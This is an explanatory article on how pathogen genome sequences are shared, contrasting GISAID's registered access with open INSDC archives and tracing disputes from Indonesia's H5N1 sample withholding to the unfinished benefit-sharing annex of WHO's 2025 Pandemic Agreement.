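# Pathogen genomic data sharing: GISAID, open databases and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

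## How pathogen sequences are shared and why the rules are disputed

Pathogen genomic data sharing is the practice by which laboratories deposit the genetic sequences of viruses and other disease-causing microbes in databases that other people can use. A sequence is the microbe's genetic code written as a string of letters; treaty texts call it sequence information or digital sequence information. Laboratories also deposit metadata, such as the date and place of the sample and the host it came from. Two systems matter most in epidemics. The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) links public archives in the United States (GenBank), Europe (ENA) and Japan (DDBJ), and anyone can download from them without giving a name (anonymous access). GISAID, a non-profit initiative that began with bird flu, holds the largest collection of influenza and SARS-CoV-2 sequences. It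 uses registered access, which means users identify themselves and accept a contract, the data access agreement, before they see the data. Scientists, governments and drug makers have argued for some twenty years over which arrangement is better and what a country that supplies a virus should get in return.

### From a patient's sample to a database

When a patient arrives at a clinic with an unusual flu, a nurse takes a swab and sends it to a laboratory. Influenza viruses and coronaviruses carry their genes as RNA, so the laboratory extracts the RNA, copies it into DNA with an enzyme and loads the copies into a sequencing machine. Most machines produce many short, overlapping fragments, called reads, which software fits together, often by aligning them with the genome of a known relative. The result is a text file of about 13,500 letters for an influenza virus and about 30,000 for SARS-CoV-2.

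The submitter adds the metadata and uploads the file. INSDC stores the raw reads in one archive and the finished, annotated sequence in another, with linked records for the sample and the study, as DDBJ's *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC)* describes. Each record has an accession number, a permanent code that later papers can use to cite it. INSDC's three member databases exchange new records daily and so hold identical information, according to *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration*.

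The laboratory that obtains a specimen is often not the one that sequences it, and the two may be in different countries. GISAID's data access agreement (2011) calls the first the originating laboratory and the second the submitting laboratory. Much of the dispute over credit and money arises from this separation, and the dispute grows when a company in a third country sells a product based on the sequence.

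Sequences have three main uses in an outbreak. A PCR test detects a short stretch of the pathogen's genome, so its designers need to know the sequence of that stretch, and they need fresh sequences to check that the test can still detect the virus after it mutates. Vaccine developers use the sequence to choose and build the viral protein that the immune system should learn to attack. Epidemiologists compare many sequences, along with when and where each sample was collected, to reconstruct how a virus is spreading and notice new variants. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on such comparisons when it recommends strains for flu vaccines twice a year.

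The response to H7N9 bird flu in 2013 shows how quickly shared sequences can lead to candidate vaccines. Chinese scientists at a WHO centre in Beijing immediately released the sequences from the first human cases through GISAID. Within a few weeks, other groups had used them to build the virus's genes and to make and test candidate vaccine viruses (Shu and McCauley 2017, *GISAID*). Shu worked at the Beijing centre, so the article's praise for GISAID comes from a participant. A manufacturer that can build a vaccine virus from published sequences no longer has to ask anyone for a physical sample.

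### Three meanings of "open"

Supporters of both systems describe them as publicly accessible, but they mean different things by it. *What Does Open Access to DSI Mean for Researchers* (DSI Scientific Network, 2024) says open access includes data being free of charge, anonymous (anyone can fetch them without registering) and reusable (users may reuse them and pass them on). A database can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *Open Access and Data Sharing of Nucleotide Sequence Data* (Arita, 2021) similarly distinguishes free access, which means only that there are no fees, from the public domain, where no rights remain and users need not even credit the source.

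INSDC is open in all three senses. Its advisers set the policy in 2002, after the race between the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera. *Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002) allows "no use restrictions or licensing requirements" in any record, and no fees or restrictions on redistribution by any party. By scientific custom, users are supposed to cite the original submission as they would cite a paper, but they sign no agreement. Arita, who heads DDBJ, put the cost of running that archive alone at 10 million dollars a year, which the Japanese government pays.

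The freedom to pass data on has led to widespread copying. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* cites a survey in which 705 of 743 pathogen databases linked directly to INSDC or downloaded from it. The copying is often automated and unmonitored, and Rohden and colleagues, who conducted the survey, judged it technically infeasible to trace every use. A researcher in a poor country gets the same data as a drug company in a rich one, but the country where the virus was found has no practical way of learning what the company did with the data.

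GISAID is only partly open. Its licence is royalty-free, and registered users may use the data to develop commercial vaccines and tests. But users must identify themselves, and they may share the data only with people who have signed the same agreement.

### Bird flu, Indonesia and the founding of GISAID

These differences go back to the H5N1 bird flu of the 2000s. H5N1 killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, and governments feared that it would become a pandemic. Since 1952 a WHO network of laboratories had collected flu viruses without a governing treaty, on the understanding that everyone would share. National centres sent samples to a few WHO collaborating centres, which analysed them and prepared the viruses that companies used to make vaccines.

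Sequence sharing was already disputed in 2004, when H5N1 spread across borders and several affected countries did not want WHO to release their data without permission. The managers of the flu database at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States responded by creating a password-protected section, open only to scientists who were sequencing H5 viruses. Others considered this too exclusive. In February 2006 the Italian veterinary scientist Ilaria Capua received a virus from infected birds in Nigeria, the first such sample from Africa. Los Alamos offered her access to the closed section in exchange for the sequence, but she refused and put it in GenBank for anyone to use.

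That August, more than 70 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates, signed a letter in *Nature* announcing a global initiative on sharing bird flu data, or GISAID. The letter's plan differed from today's GISAID. Members of a consortium would have exclusive use of the data for at most six months, and then the sequences would go into INSDC. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017) reports that Peter Bogner, the letter's first author, and some of the flu scientists came to think this would not solve the problem, because an archive with anonymous access could not assure contributors of transparency or fair treatment. Bogner was a studio executive who had experience in licensing media content but not in influenza. He and the scientists' concerns were addressed with an approach from media licensing, a licence that leaves any rights in the data with the contributor and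 binds each user by contract.

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO on 20 December 2006, while lawyers were drafting the licence, and withheld them for most of 2007. It had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, 63 in 81 cases according to UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*. According to Fidler (2008), *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the trigger was reportedly a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia gave to WHO. WHO then acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries provided viruses for free but could not afford the vaccines made from them.

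Critics replied that the refusal left WHO unable to track how the virus was evolving in the country where it killed the most people. The United States argued that the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required states to share viruses without preconditions. The regulations require states to give WHO "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples, and it is debatable whether a virus sample counts as information. Fidler thought the better reading was that states had a duty to share samples for surveillance, but found Indonesia's claim to control them legally plausible when it was made.

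Mike Leavitt, then US health secretary, accused Indonesia of seeking royalties. An adviser to the Indonesian minister replied that the country wanted no money for its samples, only a way to make future pandemic vaccines accessible to developing nations, for example through bulk purchase or tiered prices (Taipei Times, 2008).

GISAID opened in Geneva in May 2008, during WHO's annual assembly. Indonesia agreed that month to give its bird flu data to the new database but continued to withhold samples. GISAID's *Database Access Agreement* names Endang Sedyaningsih of Indonesia's health ministry among the contributors to its terms. But in October 2009, newly appointed as health minister, Sedyaningsih told reporters that samples would stay in the country until a global mechanism existed, according to the Taipei Times (2009). Indonesia evidently found a contract for sharing data easier to accept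 than the old custom for sharing samples, perhaps because the contract at least left contributors' rights unchanged. The published history of GISAID's founding relies heavily on interviews and correspondence with Bogner and GISAID, and a less friendly account might emphasize other factors.

### The 2011 influenza framework

In May 2011, WHO's member states adopted a global mechanism, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Its central bargain is to share viruses and benefits "on an equal footing" (WHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework*, 2011). Benefit-sharing here means that countries that supply pathogens receive a share of what is produced from them, such as vaccines, money or training.

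The framework is a resolution and is not legally binding, but the contracts made under it are. A country that sends H5N1 or similar viruses to a WHO centre consents to their onward transfer. A company that wants the material must sign an agreement with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating or reserving a share of its vaccine production in a pandemic, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Manufacturers also make a yearly payment towards preparedness. By WHO's count, these contracts have secured more than 940 million doses of future pandemic vaccine. They have not yet been tested in a flu pandemic, and Strobeyko points to clauses on force majeure (events beyond a party's control) and confidentiality that could make it hard to hold a company to its commitments.

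The larger gap is that the contracts cover physical materials but not the genetic sequences read from them. They apply to "PIP biological materials", which include patient specimens, virus isolates, RNA extracted from the virus and DNA copies of whole viral genes. The framework defines genetic sequences separately, as the order of the letters in a molecule, and does not list them among these materials. A company that builds its vaccine virus from downloaded sequences, as developers did with H7N9 two years after the framework's adoption, has received no biological material and does not have to sign a contract. Its use of sequences can still count towards the yearly payment, but only if the company reports it.

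Industry representatives were content with that reading and told a review of the framework that sequence data do not meet the definition, as Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, saw the reading as a threat to the whole bargain. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that WHO's advisers were looking into a fall since 2013 in the number of potentially pandemic flu viruses that countries shared. The rise of sequencing may explain some of the fall, but the timing alone is not enough to show this. The framework applies only to flu viruses with pandemic potential, so it has never covered seasonal flu or coronaviruses.

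### The status of sequences under the Nagoya Protocol

Indonesia had borrowed its main legal argument from environmental law. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognises that states control access to the genetic resources in their territory, so anyone who wants them needs the state's prior informed consent and must agree terms with it. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and with 142 parties as of 2025, implements this through permits and benefit-sharing contracts. The United States is not a party to either. Whether these rules cover sequence data depends on how the Convention defines genetic resources. It defines them as genetic material of actual or potential value, and genetic material as material of biological origin "containing functional units of heredity". Industrialised countries with large research sectors have generally argued that a text file contains no such units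 because it is information, not material, and that no duty arises unless the contract for the physical sample creates one. Developing countries have generally replied that the value of the resource now lies in the sequence, and that the right to control the sample is worth little if users can download the sequence freely. WiLDSI, a German research project that worked on a compromise, found that positions divided along these lines.

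Legal scholars do not agree either. Strobeyko states that the convention and the protocol cover only physical samples. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, say that the protocol does not expressly address sequences and that its application to them remains contested. Their description seems safer, since national laws differ. Geng and Yu reviewed the laws of all 193 UN members and found 93 with binding rules that cover pathogen-related genetic resources. Some of those laws include sequences, some exclude them and others do not mention them. Fidler argued in 2008 that a conservation treaty was a poor fit for a virus that had invaded Indonesia and that everyone wanted to eradicate, but many legislatures have since covered pathogens.

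In November 2024 the convention's parties tried to bypass the definition by creating the Cali Fund. They invited larger companies that benefit from sequence data to contribute 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, regardless of which country the data came from. Payment is voluntary in practice because the decision is not binding.

Whatever the law, border controls on pathogen samples are also weak in practice because the pathogen can spread to other countries and be collected there. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's rules on transferring genetic material held up foreign access to samples during the 2016 Zika epidemic, but US government scientists obtained the virus once it reached Puerto Rico. A sequence can be sent abroad even if the virus has not spread there.

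Different groups want control over pathogen sequences for different reasons. Laboratories that deposit sequences want credit and a say in how others use their data. Many governments in the Global South want vaccines and other benefits in return for sharing, and are pressing for them in the unfinished annex to WHO's 2025 Pandemic Agreement. Some biosecurity researchers want to keep the most dangerous data from being used to train AI models.

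## GISAID's registered access and the case for open databases

A laboratory that releases a sequence before publishing on it may find that another group analyses the data and publishes first. Scientists call this being scooped, and many of the terms in GISAID's Database Access Agreement are meant to prevent it. GISAID gives accounts only to individuals, who may not share their passwords. Users are also banned from passing data on, and Section 2b, which GISAID cites in a letter in its *Individual Two redacted correspondence* (2026), rules out indirect ways of doing so, such as copying the data into another database or letting people reach them through a separate portal. Users who publish results must acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the data and make "best efforts" to collaborate with them and involve them in the analysis. GISAID can enforce these terms without going to court, by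 suspending an account.

### Why depositors accept the terms

The release of the H7N9 sequences in 2013 is the best example of the agreement working as its supporters intend. An unaffiliated group found the Chinese scientists' data on GISAID and tried to publish first. Science's *Control Issues* (2023) reported that Nancy Cox, a former head of influenza research at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recalled that Peter Bogner talked to all the parties and the Chinese team's paper came out first. If the sequences had been in GenBank, the other group could have published without breaking a contract, and the next laboratory to find a dangerous virus would have had a reason to withhold its data until its own paper was out.

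Small laboratories have the most to fear from sharing data openly, because a team that needs days to analyse the data can easily publish before one that needs months. GISAID also gives small laboratories practical help. It gave the Congolese Foundation for Medical Research training and $100,000 for reagents, and its curators corrected problems in the foundation's data. Angie Hinrichs, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has clashed with GISAID but told Science that it had won the trust of people who previously would not share.

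This is testimony, and nobody has measured how much sooner laboratories share because of the agreement. Research Consulting's *Intelligent open science* found that laboratories shared SARS-CoV-2 genomes faster and more widely than ever before, but often too late or with too little metadata to help the emergency response.

GISAID points to its market share as a sign of depositors' confidence. According to GISAID's *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data exclusively* (2026), the 222 countries and territories counted share an average of 90 per cent of their SARS-CoV-2 sequences only through GISAID, which held 17.6 million of them on 31 January 2026. The average gives each country equal weight, so Montserrat, with 28 sequences, counts as much as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied about half of the total,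 so the share of all sequences that exist only in GISAID could be well below 90 per cent.

The figure is also weak evidence of why laboratories chose GISAID. Richard Neher, a computational biologist at the University of Basel, told Science that quality checks at the public archives could make submission slow, whereas GISAID in effect told laboratories to email their data and leave the rest to its staff. A laboratory that had uploaded its sequences once had little reason to do it again elsewhere. The 90 per cent figure does show that GISAID's terms did not put most countries off. Showing that the terms attracted them would require asking the depositors, or comparing GISAID with an open archive that was just as easy to use.

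### The case for unrestricted release

On 29 January 2021, Rolf Apweiler and other scientists published an open letter asking researchers to put their SARS-CoV-2 genomes in databases that do not restrict reuse. Apweiler was co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts Europe's INSDC archive. GISAID held more than 450,000 genomes at the time, and Apweiler argued that its ban on resharing them publicly was hampering work on the rapid rise of new variants, according to UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who co-chairs GISAID's scientific advisory council, later dismissed such criticism as partly complaints from public archives that had lost users to GISAID. Apweiler's institute did have a stake, but GISAID's restrictions do cause practical problems.

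Registered access makes it harder to check other people's work. Scientists who publish an analysis of GISAID data cannot attach the sequences, so a reader who wants to repeat it has to register and download the same records, which the depositors may have changed or withdrawn since. Bede Constantinides of the University of Oxford tried to reduce the problem with checksums, short codes computed from a sequence that let two researchers confirm they have the same one without revealing it. He told Science that GISAID did not answer a request for the bulk data he needed and later downgraded his access. Users also cannot link a GISAID record to the same virus's record in a public archive, so anyone who combines the two collections has to work out which entries are duplicates.

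The ban on resharing is hardest on people who build tools for others. In December 2020, Hinrichs applied for an automatic feed of GISAID data to display mutations on a browser that links each position in the viral genome to other scientific information (Wadman 2021, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*). Without a feed, some laboratories could download only 1,000 genomes at a time. At that limit, getting the whole collection in April 2023 would have taken 15,000 downloads. Others could download far more at once, and the reasons for the difference were unclear.

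The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the risk of being scooped. Open release helps everyone who analyses the data, but the laboratory that did the sequencing bears that risk, and the open letter could offer it no protection beyond scientific custom.

### The Wuhan market data

In March 2023 GISAID had to apply its rules to some of the pandemic's most sought-after data. In January and February 2020, Chinese scientists had swabbed surfaces at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients worked or shopped. A February 2022 preprint from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) attributed the virus in the market to infected people. It reported human genetic material in the positive samples but did not identify other animals. The raw data reached GISAID in June 2022, but users could not see them until 2023.

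An international group noticed the records on 4 March 2023 and downloaded the raw data a few days later. In *Analysis and interpretation of metagenomic data from the Huanan market*, Crits-Christoph, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2023) reported raccoon dog DNA in six samples that had tested positive for the virus. In one, from a cart, 1,252 assembled fragments matched the raccoon dog genome exactly and none matched the human genome. Raccoon dogs can catch and transmit SARS-CoV-2, and the group considered them the most likely route for the virus to reach people. The official list of animals tested at the market had left it unclear whether some species were there. The data show that the animals were present, but not that any were infected. The group also had no data from samples that tested negative, so it could not compare them with the positive ones.

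GISAID removed the records on 11 March at the depositor's request. Two days later it warned users who had the data not to publish before China CDC, whose own paper was under review at a journal. The group posted its report on 20 March, and the next day GISAID suspended the accounts of the group's members.

GISAID's explanation was that China CDC had complained. China CDC said the group had written only to announce that it would publish, and so had not made best efforts to collaborate. GISAID (2023) called the report a direct breach of the agreement and said publishing first amounted to scooping. It also said it had asked the authors for evidence on 13 March and none had replied.

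Michael Worobey of the University of Arizona replied for the authors within hours of the suspension. He attached two emails of 11 March seeking collaboration, one to the scientist who had submitted the data and one to George Gao, the preprint's corresponding author. He added that several members of the group had repeated the offer on a call that WHO convened on 14 March. The group also said it had no plans for a journal paper that would compete with China CDC's. GISAID restored the accounts the same day "as a show of goodwill" and promised to review the evidence from both sides, according to the correspondence in GISAID (2023).

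If Worobey described the emails accurately, China CDC's complaint was wrong or at least incomplete. But the group did release its analysis before the depositors published their paper, and GISAID held that the agreement forbids this. Under GISAID's reading, depositors who ignore an offer to collaborate can delay the release of outside analysis for as long as their own paper is under review. That delay may be reasonable if it means data on a new flu strain are shared a few weeks earlier, but it is much harder to justify for three-year-old samples that bear on how a pandemic began.

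### The first genome and the Science investigation

GISAID started another dispute when it credited China CDC, in its statement on the market data, with making the first SARS-CoV-2 genomes available through GISAID shortly after midnight UTC on 10 January 2020. Many virologists instead credit Edward Holmes's post on the discussion forum Virological, and Science reported that much of the evidence contradicted GISAID's claim.

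On 24 February 2023, Kristian Andersen's group at Scripps Research published a paper that cited Holmes's post, and the group lost its GISAID data stream the same day. Karthik Gangavarapu, who worked with the group, received a text from a GISAID representative called Steven Meyers with a picture of the citation and the words "good luck with getting further support". GISAID's lawyer blamed a technical fault, and access returned on 3 March. The message and the timing are on record, but GISAID denies that it cut the group off in retaliation.

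In April, Science published a longer investigation that drew on more than 70 sources and hundreds of emails. Its findings about governance rest mostly on documents and named officials. A German association, Friends of GISAID, runs the database and is not required to publish its accounts. Its board consisted of Bogner and two lawyers. One of the lawyers said complaints should go to the scientific advisory council, but Fouchier, the council's co-chair, said it did not resolve disputes. In 2012 GISAID lost an arbitration case against its first host, the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which was awarded about $800,000. A European Commission official had told Bogner of concerns about transparency. A drug industry federation that had given €500,000 was withholding further money until GISAID set up a clear process for complaints. The usual description of Bogner as a former studio executive is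 doubtful, because Science could confirm only a minor part in one television venture and a short spell at a Time Warner affiliate.

Other claims in the investigation depend on witnesses. Two scientists who had long phone calls with Meyers said the voice was Bogner's, and no virologist whom Science asked could remember meeting Meyers. GISAID replied that questions about pseudonyms "border on the ridiculous". Several researchers believed they had lost access because they criticised GISAID, and Marion Koopmans of Erasmus University Medical Center described intimidating calls from Bogner. Fouchier, also at Erasmus, praised Bogner's push for equitable sharing and blamed a vocal minority for some of the complaints.

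In a statement that April, GISAID conceded that its governance had not kept up with its growth. By 2025 it had an internal Compliance Board that heard appeals.

### The end of the data feeds

During the pandemic, GISAID agreed under separate contracts to supply some developers with automatic feeds of its SARS-CoV-2 data, which public websites used to track variants around the world. In January 2026, GISAID published its reasons for ending four of these feeds. According to its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026), the developers had lost only the feeds and could still use the database like any other registered user.

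In February 2025, GISAID cut off the data feed to Outbreak.info, a website that tracked mutations and variants. The site's developer had promised daily updates, but GISAID found that the site had gone 37 days without one while downloads continued, and that before that there had been no downloads for 46 days. The developer appealed, citing changes to software and staff, and the Compliance Board upheld the decision. The gaps are well documented, but an out-of-date website does depositors little harm, and cutting off the feed prevented the site from being brought up to date.

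GISAID's complaint against CoV-Spectrum, a dashboard for comparing variants, was more serious. The developer had promised to display only aggregate data. According to the termination letter of December 2025 in GISAID's *Web Application* (2025), the site's underlying database let anyone retrieve, without registering, the mutations and metadata of more than 17 million genomes. Software can rebuild a genome from its list of mutations by applying them to a published reference sequence. The developer had said in November that bulk download of sequences was never possible. GISAID answered with worked examples that recovered individual records from Australia and Austria, and argued that a script could do the same for the rest. Both statements could be true, since the site may have had no bulk download function but still allowed a script to collect the data. GISAID's letter does not identify anyone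 who did this.

The third case concerned a scientist with COG-UK, the British consortium that sequenced SARS-CoV-2. GISAID had halted this feed about a year before it formally ended the contract on 3 January 2026. GISAID had planted distinctive markers in the data, and people without a GISAID account were found to have data containing them. According to the letters in GISAID (2026), access logs then showed logins from many places, and staff at a university laboratory referred to the scientist's password as "our credentials". If so, this plainly broke the rule on named users. In 2022 GISAID had refused to let the same laboratory keep the data in a trusted research environment, a secure system in which approved users can analyse data without downloading them. Such a system might have met the laboratory's needs with less risk of a leak, but GISAID would no longer have controlled access itself.

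The loss of Nextstrain's feed attracted the most attention. Neher and Trevor Bedford of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center founded Nextstrain, an open-source project that builds family trees of viruses from their sequences and updates them as new sequences arrive. GISAID began supplying the data in January 2020 and stopped on 1 October 2025. It said that its resources were limited and that hardly anyone used the regional data packages Nextstrain prepared for GISAID's website, which 79 people had downloaded 88 times in seven months. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, replied that the feed's purpose was the public tree and that the packages were a by-product, added in May 2020 so that other scientists could reproduce Nextstrain's work despite the ban on resharing. In a published exchange with GISAID, they said the tree had more than 36,000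 visitors over the same seven months, and they produced emails from 2020 to support their account of the feed's origin.

GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software and hand over the finished trees. Bedford accepted on 27 October, according to GISAID's *Individual Four redacted correspondence* (2026), but ten days later he and Neher wrote publicly that the proposal was neither viable nor desirable, because they changed their methods continually and wanted to keep their analyses separate from GISAID's. They remained open to a version of it. GISAID can fairly say that it offered a way to keep the tree going, but its download count did not measure use of the tree.

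In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026), members of all four projects replied to GISAID's January statement. They accused GISAID of rewriting the history of Nextstrain's feed and compared this with GISAID's claim about the first genome.

Nextstrain's GISAID-based tree has not changed since 1 October 2025. The project still publishes weekly trees from INSDC data, but these cover fewer parts of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Volunteers who look for new variants lost tools they had used to compare findings. Bedford and Neher say that this harms surveillance, though they do not identify a variant that was detected late as a result. Some independent tracking continues. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis*, a dashboard by Honey (2026), drew on 19,109 GISAID genomes from July to October 2026. Richards (2026)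 reported in *Nextstrain virus-tracking platform moves into new phase* that Nextstrain has also received new funding from the Gates Foundation to expand its tools.

### Alternatives to GISAID

Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, lets depositors either release their data openly at once or restrict its use for a set time. The original 2006 plan for GISAID was similar. A time limit gives a laboratory a chance to write its paper and guarantees that everyone else can eventually use the data freely. It is less useful to a government that wants a share of a vaccine developed years later.

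Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) describes Pathoplexus as promising but slow to grow and in need of funding. The article argues that countries should not build a treaty system around a private body that can cut off data on its own authority. It also raises concerns about INSDC, because users can download data anonymously and the governments that run its archives could cut their funding or block access in a political dispute.

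They would rather have WHO run a database, perhaps from its hub in Berlin and on Loculus, the free software behind Pathoplexus. They suggest basing its rules on the LISTEN principles, their own framework for open but traceable access. These rules would allow automatic access, so projects like Nextstrain would not depend on favours. WHO has long run the flu laboratory network, but the authors concede that it showed little interest in building a sequence database during three years of treaty talks. It would also have to persuade countries that now send nearly all their sequences to GISAID to deposit them elsewhere.

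## What the Global South asks for and the unfinished WHO annex

GISAID's contract protects a laboratory's chance to publish first but gives the laboratory's country no claim on any resulting vaccine. Governments of poorer countries have pursued that claim at WHO. In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, whose Article 12 establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. The article sets the system's purpose and a few numbers but leaves nearly everything else to the PABS annex, which states were still negotiating in late 2026.

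### What Article 12 promises

The treaty text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) commits states to rapidly share materials and sequence information on pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", to share the resulting benefits fairly. Contracts under the 2011 influenza framework cover only physical materials, and the treaty closes that gap by naming sequence information. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so states cannot begin sharing viruses before the rules on vaccines take effect.

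The annex must also address "traceability measures and open access to data", and negotiators disagree on whether a database that requires registration can count as open access. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in *WHO* for the advocacy group Third World Network, say it can and point out that Germany has called GISAID an open-access database. GISAID does not meet the DSI Scientific Network's stricter definition of open access.

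In a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alert under the International Health Regulations, each "participating manufacturer" must give WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. The target is 20 per cent of real-time production. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility based on the manufacturer's nature and capacity.

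If a company made one billion doses of a vaccine, the target would be 200 million. WHO would receive at least 100 million of those free and could buy the rest at an affordable price, and the company could sell the other 800 million to anyone. "Real-time" suggests that WHO would get its share as the doses are made. If the company made 50 million doses in its first month, WHO could expect about 10 million of them then, at least half of them free. WHO would distribute its doses by public health risk and need, so the country that found the virus would have no special claim to them.

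A company that is not a participating manufacturer owes nothing, and a footnote leaves the definition of that term to the annex. A draft from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, would define it as a company that has "willingly entered into" a contract with WHO. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) object to this approach in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. They argue that the annex cannot oblige states to share while letting users opt in. The agreement's phrase "equal footing" supports them, but the word "participating" implies that some manufacturers will stay out.

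Access during lesser emergencies is also in dispute. For a public health emergency of international concern, the level WHO declared for mpox in 2022 and 2024, Article 12 requires only that the annex contain "options regarding access" to products. The Africa Group (2025) asked for 10 per cent free and 10 per cent at a not-for-profit price in those emergencies too. African countries have good reason to ask. During the recent mpox outbreaks, the worst-affected had very little vaccine, while the United States could offer it to any citizen who felt at risk, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements*.

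### Why developing countries want contracts

Two blocs lead the demand for binding terms. The Africa Group speaks for most of the continent, and the Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. They base much of their case on COVID-19. Caribbean states said at the July 2026 talks that pathogens and sequences had been shared promptly, but small islands had still been among the last to receive vaccines, tests and treatments. They attributed this to low purchasing power and said voluntary measures would not help them.

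Southern Africa also has a grievance over travel bans. South Africa was the first country to share sequences of the Omicron variant and reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from the region. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken before the restrictions began, which showed that the variant was already in Europe. A government that remembers this may hesitate to report the next variant. Contracts with vaccine makers would not remove the fear of travel bans, and the Pandemic Agreement gives WHO no authority to make countries "ban or accept travellers".

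The practical argument is that registration makes a database's terms easier to enforce, because WHO knows which companies have accepted them. If a company downloads a sequence anonymously, WHO would have to find that out some other way. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan say this would mean tracking thousands of users, who could easily dispute or evade their obligations.

Negotiators on both sides want persistent identifiers, permanent codes that link a sample to its sequence so that others can trace later use to the source. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Buder (2026) notes that such a code creates no legal obligation by itself. A company can also delete the code from a text file without making the sequence less useful, so the Africa Group wants a rule against removing or altering identifiers.

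In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the two blocs, submitted draft standard contracts for everyone who receives materials or sequences. Zimbabwe explained that signing would be voluntary but that nobody would get access to the materials without it. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full terms on every user from the earliest stage of research could slow science and burden small companies. They also warned that companies and scientists might bypass the system.

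The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the demand for binding contracts a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, expressly added legally binding contracts to the negotiators' mandate. The negotiators have yet to decide whether the annex will contain complete contracts or only minimum terms from which WHO would bargain with each company.

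### One virus under two designs

Two proposals tabled in July 2026 show how the system might work. Suppose a laboratory in Zambia finds an unknown coronavirus in a patient.

*The Federated Model* (2026), a set of slides by the Africa Group, describes a design in which the laboratory sends the sample to a reference laboratory, perhaps abroad. The reference laboratory must accept a material transfer agreement before the sample is shipped. The sample has a persistent identifier, and the sequence that the reference laboratory produces from it gets the same one. The sequence then goes to a node, which may be Zambia's own database, a regional hub or an international host that Zambia selects. WHO runs a catalogue that records where the virus came from and which node has the sequence, but doesn't keep a copy of the sequence.

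An epidemiologist in Brazil who wants to know how the virus is related to others registers once, accepts a data access agreement and submits the analysis to the node. The node runs it, logs the query and returns a family tree but not the sequence. A vaccine company follows the same steps and must also sign a contract with WHO to donate 10 per cent of production and supply another 10 per cent at cost, which is stricter than the treaty's "affordable prices". In an emergency the system approves and routes requests faster, but it still allows no downloads. The Africa Group may be more flexible about downloads than its slides suggest, since Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that the country providing a sequence could permit them.

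Spain presented the EU's design, *PABS Hybrid Model*, which gives Zambia a choice of three pathways for the sample. On the green pathway, a laboratory in WHO's network sends it to anyone who accepts a shipping agreement, and the recipient owes no benefits. On the orange pathway, the recipient commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later. On the red pathway, the recipient signs the contract before receiving anything.

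Zambia would have similar choices for the sequence, which it would deposit in a database that WHO recognises. Some of these databases would require registration, and others would allow anonymous access after users click to accept the terms. If Zambia chose the green pathway and a database with anonymous access, a company in Boston could download the sequence the same day without promising any vaccine in return. Zambia could also send the virus to laboratories and databases outside the system and negotiate its own terms with them, because the EU's proposal is explicitly non-exclusive.

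### Objections to the two designs

The EU and others have warned that a system like the Africa Group's could slow access to pathogen data. The Africa Group replies that federated queries take about 5 to 30 minutes and that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure already runs them across 22 countries. But that project was designed for human genomes, and it is hard to tell from query times how long a node would take to approve a new user or how well dozens of nodes would work during a global outbreak. Projects like Nextstrain would depend on every node having the computers and staff to run their software. Regional hubs would help countries that lack these, but the hubs would need funding.

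A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a result. Vaccine developers need the sequence that encodes the viral protein, so a node has to release at least that. The slides also list alignments and variant calls as outputs users may take away. An alignment normally includes the sequences it compares, and users could rebuild genomes from variant calls, as GISAID feared with CoV-Spectrum. Releasing these outputs would still let copies circulate, but blocking them would make the node less useful to scientists.

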